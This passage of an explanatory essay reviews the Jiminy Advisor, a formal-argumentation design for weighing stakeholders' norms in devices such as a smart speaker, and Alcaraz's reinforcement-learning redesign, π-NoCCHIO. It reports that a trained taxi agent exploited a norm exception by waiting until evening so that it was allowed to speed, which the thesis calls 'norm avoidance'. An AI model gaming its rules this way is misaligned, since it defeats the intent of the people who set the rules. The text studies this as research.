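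The rule for sensitive applications would thus favour the manufacturer. It avoids ranking the stakeholders openly, but the outcome at level 2 depends on a single one-way entry in the table of contraries, and the law's more specific objection is never considered.

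## Explanations, limits and later use

When a smart speaker reports its owner to the authorities, the owner will want to know why. The GDPR gives people affected by automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Liao and colleagues argue that a formal proof of what a system can do may satisfy a regulator but explains little to ordinary people. They propose taking explanations from the graph of arguments instead.

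### Explaining a recommendation

The 2023 Jiminy Advisor article starts from Tim Miller's survey of social-science research on explanation. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, they expect one or two causes rather than all of them, and a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows. The article develops only the first point and refers to other literature for the rest.

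For the smart speaker, the question is why it should report the threat instead of protecting privacy. Part of the answer traces each option to a fact and one of the user's norms. The fact is the discovery of a threat for reporting (A3) and the collection of user data for protecting privacy (A2).

The other part follows the defeats at level 4 backwards from the recommendation:

1. The Jiminy accepts A3 because only A2 attacks it, and the Jiminy rejects A2.
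2. It rejects A2 because A1 (comply with the law) defeats A2.
3. It accepts A1 because nothing defeats A1 once the selection norms rank the law first.

A program could present these steps as a dialogue where the user keeps asking "why?" and gets the next defeat in reply. If a dilemma remains, the Jiminy can offer each extension's recommendation and the reasons for it. In a large graph, a method by Fan and Toni can select the arguments relevant to the one being explained. Here it could leave out the GDPR argument, which A3 doesn't depend on.

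The explanation is accurate because it retraces the calculation that led to the recommendation, but it may not satisfy the user. If they ask why complying with the law excludes protecting privacy, the only answer is that the table of contraries lists this conflict. If they ask why the law comes first, the answer is a selection norm, which the design doesn't require anyone to justify.

### Governor and adviser

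The Jiminy's role depends on whether the agent it serves has any moral reasoning. If the agent has none, the Jiminy acts as a *governor*. The agent's planner sends it a list of possible actions, and the Jiminy blocks those that the arguments do not support. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already designed an "ethical governor", but Liao and colleagues point out that only one stakeholder assesses the actions in his design.

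The Jiminy recommends obligations such as "comply with the law", but a planner needs more specific guidance, such as whether uploading a particular recording is allowed. Deriving that guidance from the obligation could take a good deal of legal reasoning, and the article does not describe how the machine would do it.

An agent that can reason about morality may have learned its own moral theory, so the stakeholders cannot be sure what it will treat as moral. The Jiminy can then act as an *adviser*. The agent may hand over certain kinds of situation, in which the Jiminy again acts as a governor, or the agent's own moral reasoner may join the council as an additional stakeholder. "The Jiminy Advisor" leaves open how the reasoner would supply its norms, which could be difficult if it learned its morality from examples and has no explicit rules.

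The name "Advisor" is slightly misleading, because in both arrangements the Jiminy restricts what the agent may do. Users might get an off switch that would remove all these restrictions. Slavkovik and her co-authors mention the switch only briefly. It fits poorly with the rest of the design, since one stakeholder could then overrule the whole council.

### Limits and the authors' replies

Stakeholders have to foresee the situations they care about. Engineers can amend the norms offline, but someone first has to notice that one is missing. The agent gives no warning when a situation falls outside every norm, so the first sign of trouble may be a complaint. Slavkovik and her coauthors more or less accept this, remarking that people also sometimes learn only afterwards that they acted immorally.

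Another limit is the amount of computation required. Every additional argument doubles the number of sets that might be extensions. Not counting brute facts, the speaker has five arguments at level 2, six at level 3 and eight at level 4, which makes 32, 64 and 256 candidate sets. A device with fifty arguments would have about a quadrillion. The authors suggest stopping at a deadline. They also suggest a simpler method for level 4, in which the Jiminy settles the facts and rankings first, then adds the obligations and permissions.

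Much of the computation comes from using preferred extensions. Grounded extensions take far less. Alcaraz computed them for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks in an average of 6 milliseconds. At level 4, the grounded extension would give the speaker the same advice as the preferred one, since nothing defeats A1 or A6 there. At levels 2 and 3, however, the grounded extension contains no obligations. By the article's definitions, a level without obligations has no dilemma, so a Jiminy that stops at the first level without a dilemma would stop at level 2 and recommend nothing.

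Some dilemmas remain unresolved after level 4, for example because no selection norm covers the case. If the Jiminy then leaves the choice to an agent with no moral reasoning, that agent's ordinary program decides the cases that were hardest for the council. The paper leaves open which conditions guarantee, in general, that a given level resolves every dilemma, and names this question as an immediate aim for future work.

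The article reports no implementation and no study with users, so there is no evidence yet that families and manufacturers can write norms that express what they intend. In 2019, Liao and colleagues called the form of such a document an open problem. Besides the simple table of situations, the 2023 article suggests a web questionnaire with invented dilemmas. In their extended abstract, Liao and colleagues write that the shortcomings of any such method, apart from the evident engineering challenges, are difficult to evaluate at this point. They hope others will propose alternatives.

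### The two challenges from 2019

The 2019 paper left open who should set the ordering of values and how to treat the stakeholders fairly. The 2023 article has no values to order, but its selection norms do a similar job. Liao and colleagues assume these norms are given and say only that their source depends on the domain, so it is still an open question who writes them.

There is some progress, because the selection norms apply only at level 4 and only under stated conditions, and stakeholders can sometimes argue about whether those conditions hold. They cannot argue about the selection norms, because the only contrary of a ranking is the reverse ranking, and only the Jiminy's own norms can produce one. In the smart speaker example, the stakeholders can't dispute the conditions either, because these are brute facts, which outrank everything else, so the user cannot argue against the ranking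 that puts the law first.

The article's comparison with international law shows the same difficulty. The authors note that each country has its own rules for cross-border cases, whereas the Jiminy has a single set of selection norms for all stakeholders. Someone whom every stakeholder accepts must write those norms, and the article does not propose anyone.

The fairness problem remains largely unsolved. The 2019 paper raised the concern that a stakeholder might write norms after seeing everyone else's. The 2023 article sets out no procedure for submitting norms and does not pursue the earlier suggestion to use social choice theory. It does make all norms public, but this also helps whoever writes last.

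The safeguard against self-promotion works only if someone contests the fact that triggers the priority. Suppose a selection norm puts the manufacturer first when a device has a safety defect, and the manufacturer submits a norm that counts any unauthorised repair as a safety defect. If no other stakeholder has a norm about repairs, nothing attacks this classification, and the manufacturer outranks every user who has had the device repaired without authorisation. A stakeholder who submits norms last can look for such gaps.

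### Why run it live?

In the extended abstract, Liao and colleagues raise the objection that if designers identify the sensitive situations in advance, they could presumably settle each one before the device goes on sale. They again reply that stakeholders change and that decisions should be traceable. They add that engineers can widen or narrow the range of situations that the Jiminy handles.

These are good reasons to keep the stakeholders' norms separate, but weaker reasons to run the arguments on the device. The manufacturer could redo the calculation whenever a stakeholder changes, then send out a new table of decisions with the arguments attached. The speaker has four brute facts, so its table would need at most sixteen rows. The case for running the arguments on the device is stronger when there are many facts, since thirty yes-or-no facts have over a billion combinations.

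### Alcaraz's objections

Alcaraz removes the arguments from the device altogether. He presented his doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg in March 2026, with van der Torre as supervisor and Slavkovik on the defence committee. In it, he builds on the Jiminy but raises four main objections to it.

The first is privacy, because the device has to store a model of every stakeholder, and anyone who gets into the system could read those models. A manufacturer's norms might reveal how a product works or what the manufacturer has agreed with other companies. An intruder could also alter the models and so change the agent's behaviour.

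Stakeholders also lose the chance to argue strategically. In an ordinary debate, participants can choose what to disclose and when. The Jiminy requires stakeholders to disclose everything beforehand, and others can then use it against them, so they may prefer to supply very little. This objection conflicts with "The Jiminy Advisor", which presents the publicity of norms as an advantage.

Alcaraz objects that the Jiminy needs many hand-written rules and does its heavy computation while the device is in use. He also finds it unclear how the Jiminy could recognise a sensitive situation without starting the full reasoning process. The article's quick test resolves this second problem because it requires no arguments.

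The Jiminy handles uncertainty poorly. It approves actions beforehand and gets no feedback on their outcomes, so the agent may do something that seems right but isn't. Avoiding a small violation now may also make a much worse one unavoidable later.

### Learning from the stakeholders' judgments

Alcaraz's alternative, π-NoCCHIO, uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The avatars judge the agent's behaviour during training. After each action, they consider each norm separately:

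1. A program turns the new situation into a list of facts.
2. Each avatar uses the facts to build arguments about whether the norm applies or has an exception.
3. The program combines these arguments into one graph and computes an extension, preferably the grounded one. If the norm's status remains undecided, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders may break the tie.
4. If the norm applies and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives a signal of −1. Otherwise it receives 0.

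The agent keeps separate estimates of future reward and future violations. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest expected reward. A more tolerant version also considers actions whose expected violations are within a set margin of the minimum.

Suppose a self-driving taxi has stopped on the road, which a norm forbids. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop briefly to pick up customers. Under the law, however, this exception does not hold if there is a parking space nearby. If there is one, the legal argument defeats the company's, so the norm applies and the taxi has violated it.

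Alcaraz tested this on a 10 by 10 grid of road, pavement and wall tiles, with the taxi company and law enforcement as the two stakeholders. The taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The taxi can move in four directions at two speeds. It earns 100 points for delivery and loses points for time and collisions. One passenger waits at the roadside and another at a parking spot. The taxi loses an extra 5 points if it collects the second passenger, but it breaks no norm.

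He trained agents for two million steps, which took about ten minutes, then watched each one follow what it had learned. In the basic version, the taxi committed no violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79 points. The taxi is out of service in the morning, when stopping on the road is a violation, and it lost the two points because it could not predict exactly when morning would end.

In a second version, the taxi was not penalized for taking time until it had a passenger. It earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation, but it did so by waiting until evening to collect the passenger. The company had argued for an exception to the speed limit when a taxi with a passenger is running late. The program treated any taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late, so waiting gave the taxi permission to speed. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. In a later chapter of the thesis,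 he proposes ways to reduce it, though he says no method yet guarantees that it won't happen.

A third version switched the speed limit back on at random, overriding any exception, and the taxi learned to obey. The last version included a shortcut across a small patch of pavement. The strict agent did not take it, while an agent that tolerated one violation did and earned more.

### What the redesign gives up

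These experiments do not test the Jiminy's four levels. In the redesign, the avatars argue only about whether each norm applies. If two applicable norms clash, the learning agent resolves the conflict by minimising violations. The debates about exceptions are also easy to resolve, because every attack in the taxi graphs runs one way and the ranking of stakeholders is never needed. The experiments also provide little evidence about uncertainty, since the only chance events Alcaraz describes on the grid are random changes to the speed limit.

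When a learner counts violations, its choice can depend on how the norms are divided, as the smart speaker example shows (the thesis does not discuss this case). Suppose the speaker's five regulative norms all apply and count equally. Complying with the law, reporting the threat and complying with the GDPR breaks two norms, and every other compatible combination breaks at least three. The learner would therefore make the same choice as the Jiminy at level 4, without ranking anyone. But if the user had split the privacy norm into three, for recordings, contacts and location, that option would break four norms, while protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR would still break three. The speaker would then not report the threat. Alcaraz allows norms to be weighted or ranked, but someone has to set the weights or the ranking.

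After training, engineers can remove the avatars from the device. This protects the stakeholders' privacy and saves computation, but the device can no longer give the stakeholders' arguments for what it does. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident, though Alcaraz suggests that they should need something like a search warrant. An operator can switch some existing norms on or off but cannot add new ones, because the agent has not trained with them. The redesign thus gives up much of the flexibility that led Liao and colleagues to favour a live system.

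Alcaraz's avatars cannot argue strategically. He acknowledges that they depend on a fixed structure of arguments and cannot choose what to disclose, and that he has no formal guarantees of how the agent will behave. To make the debate less rigid, he suggests formal dialogue games or large language models that argue on the stakeholders' behalf. The University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, a project funded from 2025 to 2028, also focuses on dialogue, through a "Dialogue Jiminy". It again addresses whose norms an agent should obey, for what reasons, and how the agent can explain its decisions to the people they affect.
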